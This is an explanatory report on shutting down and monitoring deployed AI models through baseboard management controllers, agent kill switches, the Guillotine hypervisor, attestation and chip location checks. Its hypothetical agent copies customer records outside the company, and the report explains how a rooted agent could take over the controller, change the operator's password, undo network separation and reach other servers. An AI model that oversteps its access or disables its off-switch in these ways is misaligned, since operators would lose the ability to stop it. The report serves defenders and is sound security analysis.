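# Out-of-band control of deployed AI models: monitoring, updating and shutting them down from beneath the application

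## What an out-of-band channel is and where it sits beneath an AI system

Out-of-band management means monitoring and controlling a computer through a path, called an out-of-band channel, that depends on neither the computer's own operating system nor its ordinary network connection. Data centres have used such channels for more than two decades, mostly for routine tasks such as letting an engineer in another city restart a server whose operating system has stopped responding. On most servers the channel ends at the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small second computer on the main board. The United States cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), describes the BMC as a trusted component that works separately from the operating system and firmware and allows remote control even when the system is shut down.

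Servers that run AI models have these controllers too. Through them, the people who run a server can monitor it, update it or switch it off without cooperation from the model, the program that uses it, or the operating system beneath both. A company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many machines and have no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The management controller comes closest, since an engineer can use it to switch off a server remotely, but each server has its own.

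### The layers of a server that runs a model

The top layer of such a server is an application. It may be a simple chat window or an agent, which is a program that gives a model a task, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for (such as a database query, an e-mail or a command on another machine), feeds the results back to the model and repeats. The serving software runs under the application. It loads the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into memory, queues incoming requests, runs the model to produce output, which is called inference, and returns the result. The operating system, usually a version of Linux, runs under the serving software. It allocates memory and processor time and handles the network connection.

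The next layer is firmware, the software that sits on a component and starts it before any operating system loads. The best-known example is the BIOS, which starts the main processor, but power supplies and internal switches have firmware too. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, part of the manual for a current AI server, the DGX B300, includes a sample firmware inventory with 66 entries. The bottom layer is the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do a model's heavy arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's user guide for the DGX B300, they sit in a separate tray from the motherboard tray.

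Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so cutting the power stops everything, while stopping the serving software leaves the operating system running. But the lower layers give less information about what an agent is doing. The agent's own log might show that it has just requested ten thousand customer records. The operating system would show the same request as a process with an open network connection, and the power supply would show it as a few more watts.

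Most day-to-day management is in-band, meaning it runs through the machine's own operating system. For example, an engineer logs in and ends a process, or a monitoring program on the server reports processor usage. In-band tools are usually better while they work. Intel (2015), in the specification that most management controllers still follow, acknowledges that software running on the operating system can offer more sophisticated control and error handling than the controller can. But in-band tools fail when the operating system crashes, and an intruder who has taken over the operating system can switch them off or feed them false readings.

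The host is the server's main computer, which runs the operating system and the model. The management controller sits beside the host's layers and is wired to the sensors, the power and reset circuits, and much of the firmware.

### The management controller

The security researcher HD Moore, in *Lights Out*, a talk for the 2026 Black Hat conference, calls the controller "an always-on server attached to your server". This is almost literally true, since a controller has its own processor, working memory, flash storage, operating system (often Linux) and user accounts. It either has its own network port or shares one of the host's. In large AI installations, the controllers are usually on a dedicated network. For example, in NVIDIA's deployment guide for clusters of its DGX B200 servers, administrators reach them through a separate out-of-band network.

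The controller can respond when the host does not because it draws power from a separate standby circuit. When someone plugs the server in, this circuit powers the controller, its memory and its flash, while the host stays off. The controller starts its own operating system and begins to accept connections, so an administrator can log in before the host has run any instructions. The main circuit comes on only when somebody presses the power button or sends the controller the equivalent command. The host's firmware then starts, finds a disk and loads the operating system, and the serving software copies the model's weights into the accelerators' memory.

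When the host shuts down, the sequence does not run backwards to the end. The main circuit goes off and the standby circuit stays on. A crash of the host makes no difference to the controller, and neither does a forced restart, which Intel defines as a reset of the computer that leaves the controller alone. Only the loss of mains power stops it. (The separation is less clean than this account suggests, since host and controller share several internal connections.)

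According to Moore, a single login to the controller gives an administrator access to the host's keyboard, screen and mouse, boot media, power, firmware and text console. Through the console, the administrator can see the host's screen and type as if standing in front of the machine, but still needs a password for the host to get past a login prompt. Control of the boot media gives deeper access, because the administrator can present a disk image to the host as if it were a physical disc, change the order in which the host tries its disks, and restart it under a different operating system.

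Shutdown commands can be graceful or forced, and NVIDIA lists both for the DGX B300. The graceful command signals the operating system to close its files and stop, so although it is sent out-of-band, it works only if the operating system responds. The forced command cuts the host's power whatever state the software is in, so an emergency shutdown through the controller has to use this one.

Not every account can do all of this. The older of the two command standards gives each account one of four privilege levels, and Moore compared which functions the firmware of many products assigns to each level. Controlling host power nearly always requires the second-highest level, Operator, while updating firmware and managing accounts require the highest, Administrator. Oddly, the host's text console is assigned to the lowest level on 19 of the 22 product lines he could compare. Moore cautions that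 these levels are the ones written into the firmware, and that what a device enforces must be measured separately.

On an AI server, these powers amount to monitoring, updating and disabling the machine. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* shows that an administrator of a DGX B300 can monitor temperatures, voltages, fan speeds and event logs, as well as each GPU's identifier, firmware version and number of faulty memory pages. The administrator can also update the firmware of the host, the GPU tray and the controller itself, and can disable the machine by switching it off. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes power-management software that uses the controller to cap the power drawn by a whole server or by its GPUs alone, which can slow a model without stopping it.

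This reach also makes a controller valuable to an intruder. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the firmware in these controllers "highly privileged", and NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in it.

### IPMI and Redfish

A controller needs a language in which to take commands, and without a common one an administrator with three makes of server would need three sets of tools. The older common language is IPMI, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface, which Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell have promoted since version 1.0 in 1998. Version 1.5, in 2001, defined how commands reach the controller over a local network. Version 2.0 added encryption, new methods of authentication and a way to carry the host's text console across the network. Intel's revision history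 dates its initial release to 12 February 2004, and Intel (2004) announced it six days later. (A recent news report, The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026), misprints the year as 2024.)

IPMI is designed to make inventory, monitoring, logging and recovery, in Intel's words, "available independent of the main processors, BIOS, and operating system". The standard also lets an administrator set filters so that the controller automatically cuts the power, resets the host or sends an alert when a certain event occurs, such as a processor overheating. Automatic shutdown from below is therefore an old and ordinary feature of servers, but it is triggered by hardware events, none of which corresponds to an agent starting to do something it should not.

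Redfish is the newer standard, from the industry standards body DMTF. InfoQ's *Redfish* (2015) reported on version 1.0 in August of that year. DMTF's *Redfish Tech Note* (2018) argues that IPMI's "least common denominator" set of commands is too limited for data centres with very large numbers of machines. Redfish works like an ordinary web service. Every part of the server has an address, and a program reads a part's state with the same kind of request a browser uses to fetch a page. Some parts also accept actions such as a reset. The specification, DMTF's *Redfish Scalable Platforms Management API*, presents the design as suitable for anything from a single server to a large cloud. A version of it became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Redfish scalable platforms management API specification* (2022).

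IPMI is still in use alongside Redfish. In Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020), the four companies promoting IPMI announced that they planned no further updates to it and directed buyers to more modern interfaces such as Redfish. The announcement did not affect existing installations, and the DGX B300, a current AI server, still supports both, each on its own network port.

Whether a command is out-of-band depends on the path it takes, not on which of the two standards it uses. For example, NVIDIA's manual shows an administrator setting the controller's network address with an IPMI command typed on the host, which is in-band management of the controller.

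### Stopping an agent and stopping a server

Suppose a company runs one model on eight servers. Each server holds a complete copy of the weights, and software in front of them sends each request to the least busy server. (If the model were too large for one server, several machines would share a single copy, and losing one would halt them all.) Each server has its own management controller, and the controllers share a separate management network. Many employees use the model, and so does an agent that answers customer complaints. The agent's program runs on the third server, but its requests to the model may go to any of the eight. The agent also holds credentials for the customer database and the mail system. One afternoon it begins copying customer records to an outside address.

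The company could stop it from inside the application. Several firms now sell products called "kill switches" for this. The best known is Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. MuleSoft says operators can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account, either immediately or after current work finishes. The product revokes the agent's tokens (the digital passes it presents to other systems) and blocks the credentials it relies on. A "restore" command undoes the stop. In an August 2026 post, MuleSoft stresses that everything else keeps running and that a person still decides whether to stop an agent.

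MuleSoft also claims that the stop holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but its documentation supports a narrower claim. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch blocks an agent's identity at a model proxy, a gateway through which requests to a model pass. It works only at proxies where an administrator has applied the policy, on gateways that the customer manages itself, and for an identity that matches the blocked one character for character. The switch would not block an agent that reached the model by another route or under another name.

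Other products called "kill switches" do different things. Okta, an identity company, uses the term for a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and an authorization server, so that the agent can obtain no new tokens. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) concerns triggers that repeatedly start an agent on the same record, which wastes money but harms nobody. Axios describes a procedure at OpenAI in which an automated monitor of its agents' written reasoning alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company eventually wants to shut down severe cases with no human step. All of these act on agents and their access, far above the hardware, so the term "kill switch" means little without the layer it applies to.

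In the example, revoking the credentials is the right first move. The database and the mail system reject the agent, the proxy blocks its requests to the model, and the employees notice nothing. The logs survive for investigators. The agent's program may still be running on the third server, but it can do little. This assumes that the company knows which credentials the agent holds and that the software enforcing the block is sound. Neither assumption would be safe if the agent had found an administrator's password or gained control of the operating system.

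A forced power-off through the controller of the third server needs neither, because the agent's program stops when the processor under it stops. It is also much more disruptive. Every other request on that server fails, the company loses an eighth of its capacity, and everything in memory is lost, including evidence. The agent may also start again, because data centres commonly run software that restarts a failed program on another machine. If that happens here, the agent resumes on the fifth server with its credentials intact, because nobody revoked them. To rule that out from below, the company would have to send the power-off command to all eight controllers, which would leave every user without the model.

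A power-off is stronger than revoking credentials only in that it doesn't rely on the host to carry it out. It leaves the credentials valid and cannot recall records already sent off-site. A company facing a serious incident would want to revoke the credentials first, then cut the power if it no longer trusted the host.

### Who holds the controls

In the example one company makes every decision, so it doesn't show how control can be divided, which matters more as the stakes rise. At least four parties have some control over a deployed model. The operator runs the machines and normally has the passwords to the management controllers. The developer made the model. If the developer rents out its model to run on somebody else's servers, it may be able to end a contract or close an account, but it has no login to the controllers and cannot switch anything off. A laboratory that runs its own data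 centre is both operator and developer.

The chip maker designs the accelerators and supplies their firmware. It can influence all the servers that use them without needing access to any particular one, because operators install the updates it writes and signs.

The authorizer is whoever holds the keys that permit or stop the use of the hardware. Most servers today have no authorizer. An operator's employee with a sufficiently privileged account can cut the power alone, and needs no one's permission to leave it on. Proposals for AI chips would require such permission. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only under a valid "operating license", according to Axios. The authorizer could then stop a model by withholding the license, even if the operator wanted to keep it running. A management controller gives an outsider no such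 power, because its commands come from whoever the operator has given access.

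## When a management channel is independent of the machine it controls

A remote off-switch helps in an emergency only if the software on the machine cannot disable it first. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI systems are contained in data centres. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious, and its list of difficulties with off-switches includes AI systems that act to prevent people from shutting them down.

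A management controller looks like the right kind of switch because it is a separate computer. The argument for relying on it has five premises, one for each way in which a controller can be independent of its host:

1. Power: the controller stays on whatever happens to the host.
2. Processor and memory: software on the host cannot read or change the controller's memory or firmware.
3. Credentials: the controller accepts commands only from someone who has logged in, and the host holds no login.
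4. Network path: the controller's network connection is separate from the host's.
5. Software supplier: no single flaw or supplier can compromise both the host and its switch, or every switch in a data centre.

If all five hold, software confined to the host cannot touch the off-switch.

The argument works for most programs. The host's paths into the controller generally require root, the account with full control of the operating system, and an ordinary agent does not have it. An agent inside a virtual machine would also have to break out of the virtual machine first. The hard case is an agent that has become root on the third of the company's eight servers, because that is when the company would most want to use the controller.

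### Power

The controller's own standby circuit is the strongest reason to treat it as independent of the host, but the two can share the wiring that sets the voltage of the host's processor. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) examined a widely used Supermicro server board whose voltage regulator takes commands over a management bus. By default, that bus connects to both the controller and the rest of the system. Starting as root on the host, without the controller's password or physical access, Chen and Oswald raised the processor's voltage to nearly twice its specified maximum. This permanently destroyed the processor within seconds, and the same attack destroyed a second one.

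An agent trying to stay online would gain nothing from this, but ransomware could use it to threaten the hardware. Supermicro told the researchers that its next generation of boards filters these commands, and to their knowledge those boards are not vulnerable.

### Processor and memory

Giving the controller its own processor and memory is good security design in principle. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) explains that if a monitor shares nothing with its target, an attacker who controls the target can influence the monitor only through the channel between them, and a simple channel is hard to attack. On a server, however, the channel is complex. Moore counts five kinds of connection, three that give the host access to the controller and two that give the controller access to the host. Neither side authenticates the other.

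The most direct of these connections became public in January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260, a flaw nicknamed "Pantsdown". ASPEED, which makes the chips in many management controllers, had built bridges into its AST2400 and AST2500 models, hardware connections that let the host reach the controller's memory. According to the original disclosure, *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), the bridges were deliberate features that let engineers recover a controller during development and let the host drive the controller's hardware if the controller had no firmware of its own.

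Several of the bridges were open whenever the chip started. Through them, a process with root access on the host could read and write the controller's memory and replace its firmware without logging in to the controller or using the network. It could also halt the controller's processor until somebody cut the mains power. In the example, the company's off-switch would then stop working while the agent's server could keep running, and someone would have to cut the power at the rack.

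Firmware can close the bridges, but this has drawbacks. For one of them, the obvious setting blocks writing but still allows reading, and closing it completely removes other functions that the host may need. One type of controller restart also reopens the bridges until the firmware closes them again. The OpenBMC project, which develops open-source firmware for controllers, made its fix optional on the grounds that only each server platform's maintainers know which features their hardware uses. An operator therefore can't assume that a particular server has the fix.

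Moore reports that affected chips continued to ship for years. In a second set of slides, Moore adds a newer chip, the AST2600, to those that ship with the bridges open, and warns that the protective settings can be undone later. The 2019 disclosure and the slides of Moore's main talk cover only the two older chips, so the claim about the AST2600 needs independent confirmation.

### Credentials

Even with every bridge closed, the host has an officially supported way to reach the controller. Servers that follow the IPMI standard have a slow internal connection, the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) interface, through which software on the host sends commands to the controller.

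The interface requires no login. Moore found that OpenBMC gives commands arriving this way Administrator rights, so root on the host can add an account, change a password or replace the controller's firmware. Chen and Oswald found that root could also manage accounts and update firmware this way on their Supermicro board. HPE's controllers have their own internal channel with much the same effect, which HPE ships as a feature. This premise therefore fails by default on many servers, and the agent in the example could change the operator's password without needing to steal it.

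Vendors differ on whether an operator can disable the interface. Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* says that it cannot be disabled on Oracle's servers, and warns that any operating system user with access to the device can change the controller's settings without authentication. Usually only root has that access, but most operating systems can grant it to other users.

Intel's server boards have a "Deny All" setting that turns off the host's interface to the management controller. According to Intel's *How to set the Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Policy Control*, an administrator can undo it only through an authenticated out-of-band session, so an intruder on the host cannot turn the interface back on. OpenBMC offers an optional filter that allows only approved commands, and Lenovo lets administrators set the channel's privilege level.

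Bare-metal hosting providers, which rent out whole physical servers, have the strongest reason to use such settings. They give customers root on the host but need to keep the controller for themselves. Moore reports that these providers disable the KCS channel. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020), a paper on supercomputers, similarly recommends that on all machines with privileged users, firmware and its settings be writable only out-of-band, with in-band access made read-only or removed.

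Moore also suggests blocking the drivers that the host's operating system uses for these channels. This is weaker on its own because an intruder with root access can generally load a driver again, so the restriction has to be enforced on the controller.

### Network path

A controller with its own network port has a separate cable and switch port, and the operator can write separate rules about who may connect to it. If it shares the host's port, its traffic passes through the host's network card. Moore points out that a single access list, written with the server in mind, then covers both machines. Other computers that can reach the server may therefore be able to reach its controller too. The operator also loses the off-switch if the shared cable or network card fails.

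It isn't always obvious which arrangement a server uses. Thomas-Krenn's *Remote management Supermicro X12 and H12 Motherboards* describes a third setting, failover, in which the controller uses its own port when that port has a live connection and otherwise switches to the host's. One Identity's *IPMI failover settings* lists failover as the default on some of its appliances. It is also the default on Gigabyte controllers, and HPE's *Check the BMC Failover Mode* tells administrators to disable it again after every upgrade or reset to defaults.

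Failover keeps a controller reachable when its dedicated management cable breaks, but an engineer who unplugs that cable to isolate the controller may only move it onto the main network. Supermicro's *IPMI Firmware Security* (2014) and *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* both warn that unplugging the dedicated cable does not stop access through a shared port.

The host may also be able to change which port the controller uses. Lenovo's *Network settings* shows that on Lenovo servers this setting is in the host firmware's setup menu. Moore found that a command to the controller can also change it, which requires Administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines but only the lower Operator level on Huawei's. So if the in-band interface grants Administrator rights, root on the host may be able to undo the network separation as well. Moore adds that even servers with a dedicated port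 have an internal network link that connects host and controller without passing through any switch.

Operators can restore most of this premise. CISA's *BOD 23-02*, a directive to US federal agencies, recommends an isolated management network. Dell gives the same advice, and recommends a VLAN where a controller has to share a port. A VLAN is a virtual network that switches keep separate from other traffic on the same cables. It is cheaper than separate cables and switches, but relies on someone configuring the switches correctly. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI systems, includes a general rule on isolating components and notes that the degree of isolation depends on the mechanism. Moore would give each controller its own VLAN, so that an intruder on one controller cannot reach another.

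These measures are well known but not universal. CISA observed in 2023 that operators often overlook network segmentation for their controllers.

### Suppliers and the internal bus

The host's operating system and the controller's firmware usually come from different organisations, so they are less likely to share a flaw. The risk of a shared flaw is greater across a data centre, because many controllers may depend on the same supplier. Pantsdown affected OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's firmware because all three ran on ASPEED's chips. Supermicro had to work with ASPEED on a fix, according to Supermicro's *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities*. A buyer who chose two server brands to spread the risk could still have had the same flaw in both.

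Moore expects OpenBMC to become the common base for controllers, and lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud companies among its users. Outsiders can inspect open-source code, and a single correction can help everyone who uses it, but a serious flaw could expose the off-switches of competing companies at once. This shared risk depends on what an operator buys, and no server setting can remove it.

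The controller also depends on the suppliers of the server's other components. It communicates with network cards, power supplies and GPUs over an internal management bus. According to Moore, no device on this bus authenticates any other. The controller requests a description from each component, so a counterfeit part, or a genuine one with compromised firmware, could supply false information. Moore also found errors in the code that processes these replies, which could let a malicious component break into the controller.

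This path starts in neither the host's operating system nor the management network, so filtering the KCS interface does not block it. It matters more on an AI server because the GPUs, the most important components, are on the bus. Unless the manufacturers make changes, an operator's main options are to control where parts come from and to check their firmware.

### From the controller into the host

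The argument about the off-switch concerns only what the host can do to the controller. The controller's power over the host also matters, because an intruder who takes over the controller may be able to take over the host too. Control of the console and boot media offers one way in, and on Dell servers the controller also supplies software that the host's processor runs before the operating system loads.

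Some controllers can read the host's memory while the host is running. HPE's iLO 4 does this through a 16-megabyte window, and the host's operating system cannot detect it. In 2019 researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a host that the NotPetya malware had locked. Others demonstrated similar access from Dell's controllers the same year. Moore found this access much harder to get on machines with ASPEED chips.

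An operator can limit such access with an IOMMU, host hardware that restricts which parts of memory a device can reach. Moore says this protection "can actually matter" against a controller. But the host's firmware turns it on, and Moore describes cases in which a controller can alter that firmware and start the host without that protection.

Protection inside the processor can also fail. Intel's SGX creates enclaves, areas of memory meant to be safe even from the operating system. Chen and Oswald used the controller to lower the processor's voltage while an enclave was signing data, which caused errors in the calculation. In 66 of 253 tests, they could work out the enclave's private key from the errors.

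Together, the two directions undermine the original argument's claim that the agent is "confined". If root on the third server can take over its controller, and that controller can reach the others over the management network, the agent may be able to reach the remaining seven servers. A management network without internal barriers would then have given the agent a new route.

The practical answer for the company in the example is to filter the in-band interface on the controller's side, close the bridges, use dedicated ports with failover disabled, separate the controllers from one another, and turn on memory protection. The argument is then reasonable, though it still assumes that the controller's code has no serious flaws in the interfaces that remain open, and Moore's 2026 audit found many serious flaws.

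### Guillotine

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose building the separation into new hardware. Their design is a hypervisor, the layer that runs other software inside a sandbox and controls what that software can reach. In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that many proposed AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement. He presented the design as a possible remedy but did not evaluate it in detail.

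Server makers designed the management controller to help administrators, and most of the host's paths into it exist for convenience. Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine on the assumption that the model is hostile and will study its sandbox for a way out. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores and caches with the software it runs, and this sharing can leak information about the hypervisor. Guillotine would run the model and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate memory. The model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores could pause the model's cores, inspect and change their contents, or cut their power.

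The model would also have no direct access to networks, storage or GPUs. To use one, it would place a request in a small area of shared memory. A hypervisor core would check the request, carry it out if it was reasonable, and return the result. The hardware would stop the model from creating new executable code. Before loading a model, the control console would verify that the machine was genuine and running the right hypervisor.

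There are six levels of isolation. At the first, "standard", the model operates normally under these restrictions. "Probation" limits its inputs or outputs or adds logging, and "severed" cuts all its connections but leaves its cores on for inspection. "Offline" turns off all the cores and physically disconnects the power and network cables, but staff can reverse this. "Decapitation" damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and "immolation" destroys the installation by fire, flooding or other means.

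Seven administrators would share the control console. Any three could tighten the isolation, but relaxing it would take five. The hypervisor could tighten the isolation by itself but never relax it. The console and the hypervisor would exchange regular signals, called heartbeats, and the system would go offline if either stopped receiving them. On an ordinary server, by contrast, the host keeps running when its controller stops responding. The disadvantage of the heartbeat design is that a faulty connection could shut down a healthy service.

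Guillotine would separate memory and credentials much more strongly than a management controller does, and disconnecting its cables does not depend on software running on the model's cores. But the shared memory could still be attacked. Installations would still rely on common suppliers, so a flaw in the chip or the hypervisor could affect all of them. The design also depends on a misbehaviour detector that Mickens and colleagues leave largely unspecified.

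The paper reports no prototype or performance measurements, which is a significant gap because GPUs do most of a model's computation and the hypervisor would have to handle every request to them. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that the system would cost more to operate and that their discussion is speculative, since the models they have in mind did not exist when they wrote. They want regulators to require the system for the riskiest models.

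### Which separations hold by default

| Separation | Does it hold by default? | What a failure permits | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Mostly | On some boards, root on the host can destroy the processor through shared voltage controls | Boards that filter voltage commands |
| Processor and memory | Not on ASPEED chips with open bridges | Root on the host can read, change or halt the controller | Firmware that closes the bridges, checked on each model |
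| Credentials | No, on many servers | Root on the host gets administrator rights without a login | Filtering or disabling in-band access, if the vendor allows it |
| Network path | Depends on the product; failover is a common default | Computers on the server's network may reach the controller | Dedicated ports, failover disabled, an isolated network |
| Software supplier | Often not across a data centre | One flaw exposes many controllers | Buying decisions; no setting helps |
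| Components on the internal bus | No | A malicious part can send false data and may compromise the controller | Mainly changes by manufacturers; careful sourcing helps |
| Host memory, against the controller | Varies by product | An intruder on the controller can read or change the host's data | An IOMMU, if the controller cannot alter the firmware that enables it |

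## What can be seen of a model from below

A company that has secured its management controllers can trust their readings more than those of an in-band monitoring program, because many of the controllers' readings come from sensors on the board. However, these readings describe the machine, and the company mostly wants to know about the model.

### Sensors, logs and the console

On the third of the company's eight servers, the complaints agent is copying customer records to an outside address. That server's controller reports its power draw and temperatures. A GPU with a model loaded but no requests to answer draws much less power than one producing text, so an administrator can tell whether the accelerators are busy, and a few weeks of readings show when demand rises and falls. But power draw doesn't show what the model is writing or for whom. A polite reply to a complaint and a command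 to export a database use about the same power if they are about the same length. The agent's requests may also go to any of the eight servers, so a burst of activity may not show up on the third.

The controller's event log records hardware events, such as a restart, a failed power supply or a memory error, and when each occurred. The log is useful to investigators because it survives a host crash, but an intruder with administrator rights on the controller may be able to erase it. The agent's copying would leave no entry because it would not cause a hardware fault.

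The console shows the host's startup messages, its login prompt and the errors the operating system prints when it fails. Serving software normally writes its logs elsewhere, so the model's prompts and answers appear on the console only if someone has sent them there. Crash records can show which component failed and when, but rarely what the model was doing. Some controllers can also read the host's memory, which would reveal much more, possibly including customers' prompts and parts of the model weights.

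Finally, the controller lists each component's firmware version, so an administrator can see which machines still need a security fix. However, a compromised component can report a false version.

### Inferring the workload

Several signals together reveal more than one alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware. Training a large model uses a lot of power steadily over a long period. Training BLOOM, an open language model, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and financial models can have similar power profiles, and Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring would confuse them with AI training.

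Classifiers do better when they also have data on network traffic, memory bandwidth and processor use, most of which comes from the host or the network and not from the controller. In research that Ansari cites, such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false where training jobs are rare. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were AI training and the classifier misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag 19 training jobs and 49 others. A much smaller share of alarms would be false in a data centre that mostly trains models. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work, for example by adding irrelevant calculations.

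Even a perfect classifier would only identify the category of a job, and the company already knew that the job on the third server was inference.

### Attestation

A component can misreport its own firmware. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a report of which firmware or software it is running. NVIDIA describes how its service for data-centre GPUs produces such a report.

Software on the host requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. A measurement is typically a hash, a short number calculated from the firmware that changes if the firmware is altered. The GPU signs the measurements with a key tied to NVIDIA's root of trust, the component that checks the first firmware to load and on which everything later relies. The host then sends the signed measurements over a secure channel to a verification service run by NVIDIA. The service compares them with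 reference values that NVIDIA generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. In a sound scheme, the verifier also sends a nonce, a number used only once, which the GPU includes in what it signs. Without the nonce, an intruder could change the firmware and resend a good report saved earlier.

Root access to the host is not enough to forge the signature, but an intruder with root can stop the report from being sent. A verifier therefore has to treat a missing report as a possible failure.

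A pass shows that a chip holding the right key had approved firmware when it took the measurement. NVIDIA runs these checks daily or on demand, so a change made and reversed between checks could go unnoticed. Approved firmware can also contain undiscovered flaws. The check covers only the GPU, not the operating system, the serving software or the agent's program, so in the example every GPU could pass while the agent was copying records.

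Designers could extend the measurements upward to the serving software and even the weights if both ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area such as an Intel SGX enclave. The company could then prove which model it was running, but it would still know nothing about the requests the model was receiving.

### Reporting how much computing a model used

The same signatures could let an operator prove facts about its hardware to an outsider, such as a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a write-up of an August 2024 workshop, gives the fullest account of these proposals.

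Some laws depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations. Regulators currently rely on figures reported by developers. The workshop's proposal for compute accounting would put a meter on each chip to count something hard to disguise, such as clock cycles. The chip would sign the count with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key could check that the figure came from that chip.

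The weakness is that an operator can leave chips out of its report. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 7.8 × 10^21 in 90 days, so around 1,300 chips would cross the European threshold in that time. An operator that reported only 1,000 of them would show a total of 7.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and every signature would still be valid.

A regulator would therefore also need to know which chips had worked together. The difficulty is that few components can see the whole cluster. A server's main processor sees its own connections, and a network switch sees only the devices plugged into it. Cluster-management software has a fuller picture, but it belongs to the operator whose claims the regulator wants to check. O’Gara and colleagues suggest giving each chip a cryptographic identity, which it would have to prove before exchanging data with another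 chip, or encrypting all traffic between chips so that whoever issues the keys knows which chips are connected. (Either method could also limit the size of a cluster.)

An operator could still split a training run across clusters that appear separate, using a few compromised machines to carry results between them. This will become easier as developers get better at training over slow, long-distance connections.

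The necessary meters don't yet exist in a form that a regulator could trust. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. They might be adequate for a cooperative cloud provider, but an operator with a reason to cheat would require secure meters. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

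### Location by signal delay

Checking chips' location is the most developed of the proposals because smugglers get around US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An automatic check could establish a chip's location every hour instead of only on the day of an inspection.

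The method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable challenge. The chip signs and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal travels both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds later. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip is at most 1,500 km from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The true distance is probably much shorter, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

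If the answer had taken 40 milliseconds, the limit would be 6,000 km, which includes most of China. This wouldn't prove that the chip was in China, since a congested network in Malaysia could cause the same delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the delay "one-sided evidence" because a short delay rules out distant places, but a long one doesn't show where the chip is. A regulator could treat every unexplained long delay as a violation, but this would put honest operators with poor connections under suspicion.

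More landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be, because it must lie within the circle around each of them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, estimates about 50 miles. In the tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 167 landmarks placed one GPU within 270 km of its declared site, and the method located a newer one to within 44 km. A timing error of a fifth of a millisecond moves the limit by 30 km, or nearly 20 miles, so the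 best figures require very stable networks. Any of these accuracies would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to determine which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

The more precise estimates of a chip's location are easier to cheat because they assume a typical speed for internet traffic. An operator who rents a private fibre line can beat that speed and make the chip seem closer than it is. Estimates based on the speed of light can't be cheated this way, but they only place the chip within a larger circle.

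A smuggler might instead put a relay in Malaysia to pass the challenge on to a chip in China. The relay cannot sign the answer, so the signal still has to travel to China and back, and the delay reveals that the chip is not in Malaysia. This protection fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's private key and installs it in a device in Malaysia. The risk is serious because the suspected smuggler owns the chip and can work on it undisturbed for as long as he likes. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

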